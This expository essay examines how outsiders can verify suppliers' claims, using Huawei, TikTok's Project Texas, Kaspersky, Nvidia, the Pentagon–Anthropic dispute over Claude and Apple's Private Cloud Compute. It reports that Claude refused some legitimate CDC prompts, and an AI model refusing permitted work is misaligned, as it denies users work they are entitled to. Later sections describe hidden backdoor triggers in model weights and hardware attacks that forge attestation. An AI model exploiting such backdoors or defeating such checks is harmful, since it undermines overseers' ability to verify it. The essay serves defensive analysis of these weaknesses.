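Ministers had already acted in July 2020, when they banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and ordered operators to remove their existing Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2027 (UK Government, *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*, 2020). The government later issued legal notices to 35 operators, according to its *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022). *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, argued that the NCSC's advice concerned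 Huawei's ability to function as a supplier under sanctions that Washington seemed determined to make effective, and reflected no new assessment of China's intentions. It acknowledged that the change also suited a different political climate.

Britain excluded Huawei without announcing that it had found a backdoor, while the NCSC was still praising the centre's work as world-class. The centre's assurance covered particular products made with particular chips and tools. Once Huawei had to change those chips and tools, a decade of inspection provided little evidence about the products it would sell next. The government has since closed the Oversight Board and, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*, replaced it with "stronger departmental governance arrangements".

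### Project Texas

TikTok had to answer allegations that ByteDance could give American users' data to the Chinese government and could adjust the app's recommendations to suit Beijing. It negotiated with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies that reviews foreign investments for security risks. TikTok called its proposal Project Texas, probably after Oracle's home state, and had started work on it in March 2021.

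The plan would separate the American business from the rest of the company by creating a subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security (USDS), to control content moderation and American users' data. According to Lawfare, TikTok would nominate the subsidiary's directors and CFIUS would review them, and the board would report to CFIUS instead of ByteDance. Oracle would store the data and monitor what entered and left. A TikTok official told CyberScoop that other outside auditors would help verify that the app was neither promoting content for Beijing nor sending it data.

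Oracle would also inspect the source code, compile it and deliver the app to the app stores. This would avoid the problem that had held up the Banbury centre for years, because an inspector who compiles the binary does not have to check that someone else's binary matches the source code.

TikTok carried out much of the plan without waiting for approval. According to TikTok, Oracle was storing all new American traffic by July 2022 and began reviewing the app's code that August. Fortune (2024) put the cost of the project at $1.5 billion.

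The US government rejected the plan, partly because of the amount of code. David Newman, a senior Justice Department official, told a federal court in 2024 that ByteDance had reported 2 billion lines. He said Windows had about 50 million and Zoom 10 million. Oracle had estimated that reviewing the code would take three years even if nobody changed it, and ByteDance was changing it regularly, according to Complete Music Update (2024).

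NASA's engineers spent about four months on 280,000 lines of Toyota's code. TikTok's code was about 7,000 times as long. Oracle would have had to review 1.8 million lines a day to finish in three years, so it must have planned to use automated tools for nearly all of the work. Such tools are good at finding familiar mistakes, but a programmer who knows which tools the inspector uses can write code that they will not flag.

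The size of the code is less of a problem for the rest of the plan. If all data must leave through a gateway that Oracle controls, Oracle can monitor the gateway without understanding every line of code behind it. This narrows the claim from "nothing in the code sends data to China" to "no data has left through this gateway for China", which is much easier to check.

However, employees can also send data out themselves. The Justice Department said that TikTok employees had used Lark, ByteDance's internal messaging system, to send sensitive information about American users, and that some of it had ended up on servers in China. Fortune reported that officials cited these transfers to explain why Project Texas was not enough. Reading the app's source code would not have revealed the transfers, because the app had not sent the data.

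The government also said that it lacked the resources to monitor such a complicated agreement and did not trust ByteDance to keep to it. TikTok replied that officials had stopped engaging. Its last meeting with CFIUS was in September 2023, according to the Dayton Daily News. TikTok, too, cited the size of the code in its lawsuit, arguing that separating millions of lines from ByteDance, as a sale would require, was technologically impossible. That argument did little to support Project Texas, since it implied that the American app would keep depending on engineers in China.

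President Biden signed the law in April 2024, and TikTok challenged it as a violation of free speech. A federal appeals court upheld the law in December 2024, accepting the government's judgement that it could not adequately monitor compliance with TikTok's proposal. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld it on 17 January 2025, two days before the deadline for a sale. The justices relied on the danger that China could obtain the data of some 170 million American users, and held that alternatives such as Project Texas did not make the law unconstitutional. They did not have to decide whether ByteDance had ever given Beijing any data. A company can therefore lose a national security case because of what it might do in future, which no inspection of its present code can rule out.

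President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement while his administration arranged a deal, which closed in January 2026. A new joint venture, in which ByteDance kept just under 20%, took over the American app's data, algorithm and content moderation. Oracle became an investor and the venture's "trusted security partner", with much the same job as before. Bloomberg Government's *Oracle's Role in TikTok Security Panned as Rerun of Flawed Plan* (2025) reported that critics called this a repeat of a plan the government had already found inadequate. Senator Markey complained in *Letter to Oracle on TikTok USDS* that Oracle would only "assist" the venture in reviewing source code and had refused to brief his staff on what this involved.

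The government accepted Oracle's inspections once ByteDance no longer controlled the company under inspection, even though TikTok's code was no shorter than before. This suggests that ownership had mattered more to the government than the method of inspection. Oracle was arguably less independent than before, since it now owned part of the business it was checking.

### Kaspersky's transparency centres

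In September 2017 the US government ordered its agencies to remove software made by the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, fearing that Russian intelligence could exploit it. Kaspersky responded, without any agreement with the US government, by opening transparency centres, the first in Zurich in 2018. There, customers and governments could read its source code, examine its updates and compile the code to check that it matched the released product.

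In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned all sales of Kaspersky's antivirus software to Americans. It cited Russia's legal power over the company and the capabilities of any antivirus program, which has deep access to the computer, receives new instructions several times a day and may upload suspicious files to its maker. Kaspersky had acknowledged in 2017 that its software once copied secret American hacking tools from a user's home computer, because it had correctly identified them as malicious. Visitors who inspected the code in Zurich could confirm that the upload function existed and worked as described, but they could not tell from the code whether the company would misuse it, because that depended on people and governments.

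### Escrow as a procedure

A company that does not want to run a permanent laboratory can put its code in escrow. Businesses have long used escrow as insurance. A supplier deposits its source code with an independent agent, who releases it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt. The same procedure can preserve evidence in a dispute, but only if the parties carry out every step.

The company first deposits the source code and everything needed to compile it, including other companies' components, the compiler and written instructions. The deposit may be incomplete, as was the program Huawei sent to Banbury until 2017, so the agent's engineers try to build the product on a clean machine using only what was deposited. If the build fails, something is missing. If it succeeds, they compare the result with the version that customers have.

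The agent then publishes a dated fingerprint of the deposit and another of the finished program. Customers can check the second fingerprint against the copy on their own device.

Before any dispute begins, the contract should state who can demand an inspection and on what grounds, what tools the inspectors may use, and what they may publish. The parties also have to repeat the inspection for each new release, which is manageable for equipment with a few updates a year but much less so for an app that changes daily.

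### A sealed deposit of an AI model

Suppose a newspaper accuses an AI developer of making its chatbot give worse advice to people from a certain country. The developer could quietly correct the chatbot before inviting testers in. A sealed copy held by a third party would let testers examine the system as it was when the accusation was made.

The deposit would have to include the system prompt and the serving code as well as the weights, because all three affect a chatbot's behaviour. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the developer places before the user's text. The serving code passes requests to the model and returns its answers, and it may also send different users to different models, filter some answers or add instructions that the user never sees. The agent would also need any separate filtering models, the settings that control randomness, and a log of which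 version was in use and when.

Investigators could then repeat the newspaper's questions on the preserved system. They could also read the system prompt and serving code for any rule that treats those users differently. Both are ordinary text, and the parts that handle a user's location are probably short enough for a small team to read completely. The developer can therefore come close to proving that the prompt and serving code contain no such rule.

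A developer that makes its first deposit after the accusation can tamper with the system beforehand. Publishing a hash commitment with every release would be better and takes almost no effort. The developer has to publish exactly one for each version, because otherwise it could commit to both a clean model and a biased one, and later produce whichever suited it.

The agent also has to check that the deposit works, by running it on a set of prompts and comparing its answers with those of the public service. This is less exact than comparing two binaries, because the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. The chips that run large models round their calculations slightly differently depending on how they group requests. The agent therefore has to compare the probabilities that the two systems assign to each possible next word, and decide how large a difference to tolerate.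 If no difference is larger than that, the rule of three gives an upper limit on how often the systems could differ on prompts of that kind. The developer could still be giving a few selected users something else, and to rule that out, investigators need evidence from the servers, such as attestation.

The larger difficulty is that nobody can read weights as the Banbury inspectors read code. In a sense, the weights are the binary, and the nearest thing to source code is the training data and the training program. Even with all of both, a reader could not tell how the model will behave. There is also no practical equivalent of a reproducible build, because investigators would have to repeat the training run, at enormous expense for a frontier model, and small differences in rounding could still produce different weights. A deposit lets investigators query the model as often as they like and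 examine its internal workings, but they could still miss a backdoor.

Escrow also gives thieves a second place to attack, and few escrow agents are likely to protect their systems as heavily as a leading AI developer does. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. A thief could rent suitable chips and run the model straight away, with its safeguards removed, whereas someone who stole Huawei's source code would still need factories and engineers to use it.

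Encrypting the deposit reduces this risk. The developer can divide the key among itself, the agent and a court-appointed expert, so that any two of them can open the deposit together. This prevents a dishonest agent from stealing the weights alone and the developer from blocking an inspection alone. But investigators have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and running it takes many specialised chips. The safest place to do this may be the developer's own data centre, where the investigators would depend on the accused company's machines, as NASA's engineers did at Toyota.

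The developer can avoid most of the added risk by keeping the weights and depositing only their fingerprint. It then has to preserve every released version and produce the matching file on request. An agreement should say in advance what happens if it cannot produce a file, because investigators could not tell from its answer whether it had lost the file or destroyed the evidence.

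## Nvidia and Anthropic: denying a remote kill switch

A remote kill switch lets a supplier disable a product after a customer has installed it. In July 2025 Chinese regulators asked Nvidia, the American company whose chips train and run many leading AI models, whether it could disable chips it sold in China. In March 2026 the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, accused the AI developer Anthropic of being able to disable or alter its model Claude during military operations. Both companies denied having such an ability. In each case the accuser, or companies under its jurisdiction, controlled the machines, so the accuser could check much of the denial without the supplier's help.

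### The summons over Nvidia's H20

The H20 is an AI chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US limits on exports to China. The US government blocked its sale in April 2025 and lifted the block in mid-July. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator demanded that the company explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks" and provide supporting documents.

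The regulator said unnamed American AI experts had described Nvidia's technology for tracking, locating and remotely disabling chips as mature. It also cited US lawmakers' call for tracking features in advanced chips sold abroad. If the experts were right, Nvidia could have built a kill switch, but neither point was evidence that the H20 contained one.

Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Its longer denial, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argued that a kill switch would be a permanent flaw for hackers to exploit in chips that also run MRI scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. Nvidia compared the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also cited the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency introduced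 in 1993. Researchers found fundamental flaws in that chip.

These are good reasons for Nvidia not to want a kill switch, but the company published no test results with them and did not invite outsiders to inspect the H20. The Clipper chip was also an awkward example to give a Chinese regulator, because it had a backdoor and the US government had promoted it.

In the following weeks, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth in the quarter to late October 2025, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter to late April, which was mostly before the American block. Nvidia blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China. The Chinese government also wanted companies to buy domestic chips, so the lost sales don't show that officials believed the allegation.

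### Testing a chip for a kill switch

To stop a chip remotely, a supplier needs a way to deliver the command and a mechanism in the chip that carries it out. A data-centre chip normally has no radio, so the command would have to come through the server that holds the chip. Investigators can look for the mechanism inside the chip or monitor the server's connections.

Inspectors would naturally start with the chip's firmware, the software that runs on its small control processors. With the source code, they could search for any function that halts the chip, then compile the code and compare the result with the installed version, as the Banbury centre did with Huawei's products. They would probably find such functions, because chips have to shut themselves down when they overheat, and would then have to work out who could trigger each one. They would miss a switch built into the circuits, and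 their findings would be out of date after the next firmware update.

Inspectors could study Nvidia's design files to look for a switch in the circuits. But the H20 has tens of billions of transistors, and the design is one of the company's most valuable secrets. The files would also only show what Nvidia asked the factory to make.

A teardown doesn't require Nvidia's cooperation. Investigators could buy an H20, check the circuit board for unexplained parts, then grind the chip down layer by layer and photograph it under an electron microscope. They could be fairly sure of finding a separate radio transmitter on the board, but they could easily overlook a small circuit that waits for a secret command, since they'd have to recognise its purpose among billions of legitimate transistors. The photographs also wouldn't show what the firmware does. And because a teardown destroys the chip, investigators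 could examine only a sample.

Investigators could monitor traffic without damaging the chip by putting an H20 server on a network with a single exit and recording everything that passed through. This would probably catch a chip that regularly reported its location or requested authorization to run. It would miss a switch that sends nothing and does nothing until it receives a command. Investigators might record the command and still not recognize it if the sender had hidden it in ordinary-looking data.

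Cutting a data centre's outside connection is more effective than monitoring it. If the chips keep working without the connection, nobody can switch them off over the internet. Staff would still have to bring in software updates, which could carry a shutdown command. A supplier could also build in a timer that stops a chip unless it receives a new licence, so isolating the chip would eventually shut it down. Investigators could test for a timer by running isolated chips for six months, but they would miss one set for a year.

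None of these tests could establish Nvidia's full claim, which covers all its chips. A combination of them could have supported a narrower claim, for example that a random sample of H20s running a particular firmware version had worked for six months without any outside communication.

### American proposals for location checks

Nvidia's denial was less convincing because of the lawmakers' proposal that the Chinese regulator mentioned. In May 2025, members of Congress Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require "security mechanisms" in high-end chips to detect smuggling or exploitation. Foster, who trained as a physicist, said the technical tools already existed to keep powerful AI technology out of the wrong hands. Tang reported in August that the bill had not advanced.

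One way to check a chip's location is to measure how quickly it replies to a server. The server, at a known location, sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes *t* seconds, the chip is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server, or about 1,000 if the signal travelled through optical fibre, where light is slower. The chip's owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away but can't make it seem closer. The method can confirm that a chip is roughly where its owner says it is, but it can't find a smuggled chip whose owner doesn't let it reply.

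A location check does not disable anything by itself, but it becomes a kill switch if the chip needs a licence to keep running and the issuer renews the licence only after a successful check.

The bill was weak evidence about the H20s already on sale, and if anything it suggested that they lacked such features, since lawmakers have less reason to require something that already exists. But it made Nvidia's promise about the future less credible, because Congress could require the company to build what it had said it never would. By December 2025 Nvidia had developed software that could estimate a chip's country from communication delays. Customers could choose whether to install it, and Nvidia had already argued that optional software under the user's control was different from a hardware backdoor. Still, the software made the regulator's claim about the company's technical ability more plausible.

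### The Pentagon's accusation against Anthropic

The most detailed public account of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

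That autumn the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February 2026 to accept. It refused, and on the day of the deadline President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems.

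Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, made a four-page technical case against the company in a memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it felt that the department had crossed one of the company's red lines, but he did not explain how Anthropic would reach a model on a military network. He also warned that the model could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the military would be relying on a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

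His suspicion rested partly on a conversation in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Michael took this as a sign that the company might make its software stop working. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses media reports that Anthropic gave the court to identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to the use, and Michael identified no attempt to stop it.

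### Anthropic's sworn answer

Anthropic answered with sworn declarations from its chief science officer and its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. Lin's order summarises Ramasamy's technical explanation, in which he addressed the possible routes of interference one at a time.

He first explained that a deployed model's weights stay as they were when Anthropic delivered them, so the model cannot degrade or change on its own. Anthropic also cannot patch Claude like ordinary software. It has to train a new model and replace the old one completely. This dealt with Michael's worry about drift, at least for a model already in use.

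Anthropic also does not run the military's copy of the model. It provides the model to the department or one of its main contractors and has no further part in the deployment. Anthropic's staff cannot log in to access, alter or shut down the model, and they cannot see what military users ask it.

The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect and sometimes block uses that Anthropic considers harmful. Similar safeguards in Claude Gov would have given Anthropic an obvious way to interfere, but Claude Gov has only a limited monitor that assigns risk scores to prompts. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block or change an answer.

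A new version of Claude could behave differently, but it reaches the military network only if the department approves it. Before each deployment, the department and the cloud companies involved run security tests and their own evaluations. They give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic responds to feedback but does not run or supervise the tests.

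In April, Anthropic repeated its denial in a 96-page filing to the federal appeals court in Washington, partly to answer questions from the judges, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*.

The declarations by Anthropic's executives were stronger evidence than such declarations usually are, because they described a network that the department and its contractors controlled. A company's statements about itself are usually weak evidence, even under oath, but here the department was better placed than anyone to find an Anthropic account or open connection and had every reason to contradict the company. It submitted no evidence of an account or connection, and it reported no wrongdoing from an audit it was conducting of the Anthropic technology already in its systems. Lin therefore treated Anthropic's lack of access as undisputed,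 though she had not tested the network herself.

### What isolation leaves open

The arrangement supports only the claim that Anthropic cannot reach the copy of Claude on the department's network. That copy would keep working even if Anthropic went bankrupt or cut off its other customers. But the contractor that runs the platform could presumably switch it off, so the department has to trust the contractor instead of Anthropic.

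Isolation also does not remove any behaviour that Anthropic trained into the model before delivery. Fixed weights still produce different answers to different inputs, so a developer could train a model in advance to refuse certain tasks, or to give bad advice when it sees a particular phrase or date. That backdoor would work on the isolated network without the developer sending anything further.

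Refusals can cause trouble even when they are neither secret nor malicious. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, because the agency was using the general commercial version. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and Lin found nothing to suggest that the agency suspected malice. Government lawyers still cited the incident repeatedly. It was poor evidence of a kill switch, but it was a fair example of a developer's choices preventing a government customer from using a model as it wished.

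Testing before deployment should catch this kind of refusal, because it occurs on ordinary tasks. Testing is much less likely to catch a deliberately hidden trigger, because testers would have to include the right phrase by chance.

Lin observed that the department had offered no evidence that its tests were inadequate. That was a sound legal criticism, since the department was using the risk to justify severe penalties. The tests may still have been unable to rule out a hidden trigger, but the same doubt applies to every developer's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other black-box AI.

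Each update raises the problem again. The department can reject a new version or test it for longer, but meanwhile its existing model falls further behind.

### The government's second argument

The government soon stopped defending its original accusation. On 17 March 2026 Michael declared that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he submitted another declaration that discussed only the risk from updates. In later filings, the government's lawyers wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". They now feared that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously" change a model before delivering it, which they called model poisoning.

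Anthropic's evidence had therefore rebutted the claim about access, but the government replaced it with a claim about training, which is far harder to disprove. The government's lawyers had no evidence that Anthropic had poisoned a model or planned to. They argued that the department could no longer trust the company, citing its public criticism and its questions about military use.

Lin saw the change of argument as one of several signs that the stated reasons were a pretext. Another was that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, to say that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract. The government also kept discussing how to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, for sensitive work. She found it hard to reconcile this with a real fear of sabotage.

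### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts. The California case concerned a procurement law, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. She held that the law targeted covert acts and did not apply to a supplier that openly insisted on contract terms. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She wrote that the risk assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding" of the technology that the company could easily have corrected.

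The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, considered the broader Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtained AI during an active conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that two of the three judges appeared sceptical of Anthropic's case at the hearing on 19 May.

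Those two judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, ruled for the government on 25 September. The 2018 law covers anyone who may sabotage a product, add malicious functions to it, or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny its use. The majority read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, even openly and without a bad motive, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis by CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court. Under that reading, the restrictions that Anthropic openly built into Claude could count as manipulation. The court noted that these restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

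Bot Mutiny reports that when Anthropic said it had no backdoor or remote kill switch, the court replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the department cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". This reply made the evidence about access largely irrelevant. Anthropic could not deny that it shapes Claude through training, because every developer decides how to train its models. It could only argue, as it did, that the law required hostile intent.

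Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson agreed with Anthropic on that point, writing in her dissent that the law did not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). If the majority is right, a developer that proves it has no access to a customer's system can still qualify as a supply-chain risk because it trains the model to refuse some requests.

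The appeals court's decision left the designation under the 2018 law in place without overturning Lin's ruling on the other designation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On 20 November, while the request was pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

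### When the accuser controls the network

A claim about access is unusually easy to prove when the accuser runs the network, because the accuser can check the finite list of possible routes in. The network's operators know which cables leave the building, which accounts exist, who may enter and which files they have installed. They can record a fingerprint of the weights on delivery and later compare it with the running copy's files, which would reveal any substitution. They can also disconnect the system for a week to see whether Claude still works. Because the operators run these checks themselves, the supplier cannot suppress an unwelcome result.

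China was in a similar position with the H20s in Chinese data centres, except that a chip is harder to inspect than a network and might contain a timer. Someone who uses Claude over the internet can't do any of this and needs other evidence, such as attestation.

Isolation is expensive for the customer, which must provide its own secure computers and staff to run them, and must test and install every update. The developer must also let its weights leave its own data centres, which carries the same risk of theft as depositing them in escrow.

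Anthropic cannot see how the military uses Claude, so it also cannot tell whether the military is using it for the lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance that Anthropic's terms forbid. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that those limits are purely contractual and that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them.

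## Apple and Anthropic: showing what runs on a company's servers

In July 2019 the Guardian reported that Apple's contractors regularly heard private conversations recorded by Siri, the company's voice assistant. A whistleblower said the recordings included medical consultations, drug deals and couples having sex, and that Siri often started recording by accident. Apple replied that reviewers heard fewer than 1% of daily Siri requests, and only to improve the service. It suspended the reviews, apologised, and later reviewed recordings only from users who had opted in.

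Customers sued anyway, alleging that Apple had recorded them without consent and disclosed their conversations to advertisers. Two of them said they had seen adverts for Air Jordan shoes and Olive Garden restaurants after mentioning them aloud. Apple denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $95 million in a settlement that became public in January 2025. The settlement did not establish what had happened to the recordings. Unlike the Pentagon, which could check its own network for Anthropic's access, Siri's users had no way to inspect Apple's servers.

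Apple faced the same problem in 2024, when it announced AI features for its phones and computers. Some of these features needed a larger model than a phone can run, so Apple would have to send users' emails and notes to a data centre. It built a system called Private Cloud Compute (PCC) to let outsiders check what its servers do with these requests. PCC can't show what Apple did with earlier Siri recordings, but it is one of the most thorough attempts by a company to prove that it does not keep its users' data.

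### What Apple claims about PCC

Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security firm's assessment, explains that methods for computing on encrypted data do not yet scale to large language models. The server therefore has to read the request, so encryption alone is not enough and users need evidence about what the server does next.

According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, PCC servers use a request only to answer it, delete it afterwards and never make it available to anyone at Apple. To support this, Apple left out features that most data centres rely on. Engineers cannot log in to a server remotely, even during a breakdown, and the servers have no general-purpose logging. Each server also changes its disk encryption keys at every restart without saving the old ones, so anything left on the disk becomes unreadable.

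These omissions give inspectors fewer places to search, but they help only if the servers that handle users' requests run the software Apple describes. Attestation is meant to establish that they do.

### How a phone checks a server

Each PCC server contains a security chip with secret keys that Apple says nobody can copy off the chip. Apple issues a certificate confirming that the corresponding public keys belong to a genuine PCC server.

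When a server with attestation starts up, it fingerprints its software piece by piece. Engineers call this measured boot. In a common version, the chip starts with a fixed value *M*₀ and updates it for each component *c* before that component runs:

*Mᵢ* = H(*Mᵢ*₋₁, H(*cᵢ*))

Here H is the function that computes a fingerprint. Each value depends on the previous one, so changing any component or the loading order changes the final value. A malicious program cannot erase its own fingerprint, because the chip records it before the program starts. PCC servers also run only code that Apple has signed and approved for that server, and they cannot load additional code later.

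The chip then signs a report containing the final measurement. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three things the recipient should check: that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, that the measurement matches approved software, and that the report contains a random number the recipient has just supplied. The random number prevents a server from reusing a report made before someone changed its software.

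The recipient also needs to know which measurements to accept. Apple publishes the measurement of every PCC release in a log that it can add to but cannot edit without detection. Such logs typically combine the fingerprints of all their entries into one. If Apple deleted an entry, anyone who had kept the earlier combined fingerprint could see that the log no longer matched it.

Finally, before sending a request, the user's device encrypts the key needed to read it, so that only servers whose measurements appear in the log can recover that key. A server running unlisted software might receive the request but could not decrypt it.

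Apple could still add a version that spies on users to the log. It has promised to publish each release's software within 90 days of logging it, or when the relevant software updates become available, if that is sooner. A malicious release could therefore handle requests for up to 90 days before outsiders could examine it. They would eventually have permanent evidence of it, which should deter a company that wants to keep its customers.

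Apple could also try to spy on one person by sending that person's requests to a compromised server. PCC makes this harder by hiding the user's identity from the system that assigns requests to servers. An outside company relays the traffic so that Apple doesn't see the user's internet address, and each request carries a single-use token in place of an account name. So an attacker who controlled one server would receive only a small, fairly random share of requests.

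### What researchers can inspect

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* invites outsiders to download the software for each release and run it in a simulated server on a Mac, where they can modify it and watch how it handles requests. They can also read the source code for some components, including the one that checks attestations and the one that filters logs.

Apple offers up to $1 million to anyone who can run arbitrary code on PCC through a remote attack. It offers up to $250,000 for a remote attack that exposes a user's request outside the protected system, and up to $150,000 for exposing one from a privileged position in the network. It also offers up to $100,000 for running code that attestation does not cover, and up to $50,000 for finding an accidental disclosure caused by a configuration mistake.

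In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026), Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues point out that Apple has published only part of PCC's source code and that PCC has no reproducible builds. Researchers therefore can't check the servers' binaries against the published code. They still have to do much of their work by reverse-engineering the binaries, which means working out what each program does from its machine instructions.

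Dittmar and colleagues did this for the software on Apple's devices and also tested how the servers responded to altered tokens. The devices did use the PCC protocol, but the servers were less strict than Apple's documents suggested. They accepted a supposedly single-use token between two and five times. They also accepted a second type of token, which shows that a device is allowed to use PCC, after the researchers overwrote its signature with zeros. The published source code contains a check for that signature, but the check appeared to be switched off. When the researchers reported these problems, Apple clarified its documentation but did not change the checks.

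None of this showed that Apple was keeping anyone's data. The faulty checks mainly controlled who could use the service. But the researchers also found that the server processing a request receives enough information to link it with others from the same device, which does bear on privacy. Earlier requests did not influence later answers, as the researchers would expect if the server deleted its data, but a server could also store requests without using them in answers.

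### Attacks on the hardware

Companies that don't design their own chips can get a similar guarantee from a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that isolates a computation from the machine's owner and can attest to it. Intel and AMD sell server processors with this feature, and Nvidia has extended it to AI chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a user can check reports from both the processor and the AI chip before trusting the combined system.

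The processor encrypts everything it stores in the server's memory chips, so in theory someone who taps the connection between the processor and the chips sees only scrambled data. In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed that cheap devices placed on that connection could defeat the protection.

One weakness of the encryption is that identical data at the same memory address produces identical scrambled data until the key changes, so an attacker can learn secrets from the patterns (Sakurai, 2026, *TEE Anchor*). The TEE.fail attack of October 2025 exploited this with equipment costing under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek. The researchers obtained the secret keys that sign attestations. With those keys, an attacker could run an AI model without any protection while sending its users valid-looking reports. Battering RAM, another attack from 2025, made different memory addresses refer to the same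 physical location, using a device that cost less than 50 euros according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university behind the attack.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack on systems that lack a guarantee called freshness. Without it, the processor can decrypt what it reads from memory but cannot tell whether the data is the latest version. The researchers built a device that made the memory ignore selected updates, so the processor carried on with old data. On Intel's system, they replaced the measurement of a machine containing a backdoor with that of a legitimate one. Intel's own software then issued a valid report that identified the backdoored machine as the legitimate one. The parts cost $159, and an attacker could install the device in minutes. The attacker must also control the server's software, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack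 Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

Intel and AMD had already said that they did not promise protection against such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintained that the attacks were out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said that AMD planned no mitigations, for the same reason. A complete fix would require new hardware. Sakurai notes that an older Intel design resisted this type of attack, but Intel discontinued it partly because it was slow.

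Some attacks need no physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes how the operator of an AMD server can forge attestation reports using only software. In August 2026 Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026) disclosed flaws in Intel's firmware that could let an operator bypass attestation checks, and said that Google had updated its servers. Updates can fix many such flaws, and a user can refuse attestations from servers without them, but neither step helps against a weakness in the memory design.

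### When the accused owns the machines

Intel's and AMD's position is reasonable for a hospital that rents servers from a large cloud provider and mainly fears hackers, who have no physical access to the machines. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, explains that its security model assumes the cloud company might attack through the software it operates but will not attack the hardware. That assumption is much less reassuring when the suspect is an AI developer that runs its own data centre, because the developer would have the physical access needed to attack the hardware, control of the software and probably some excellent engineers.

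Attestation normally shows which software is running, but not whose machine it is running on. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker could let a user verify a legitimate server and then divert the connection to a compromised one. The problem affected Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp. Sakurai proposes that organisations sign a list of the processors they own, so that users can reject an attacker's machine. This would protect a developer's customers from outsiders, but Sakurai explicitly assumes that the organisation protects its own machines, so a developer could not use the list to answer an accusation against itself.

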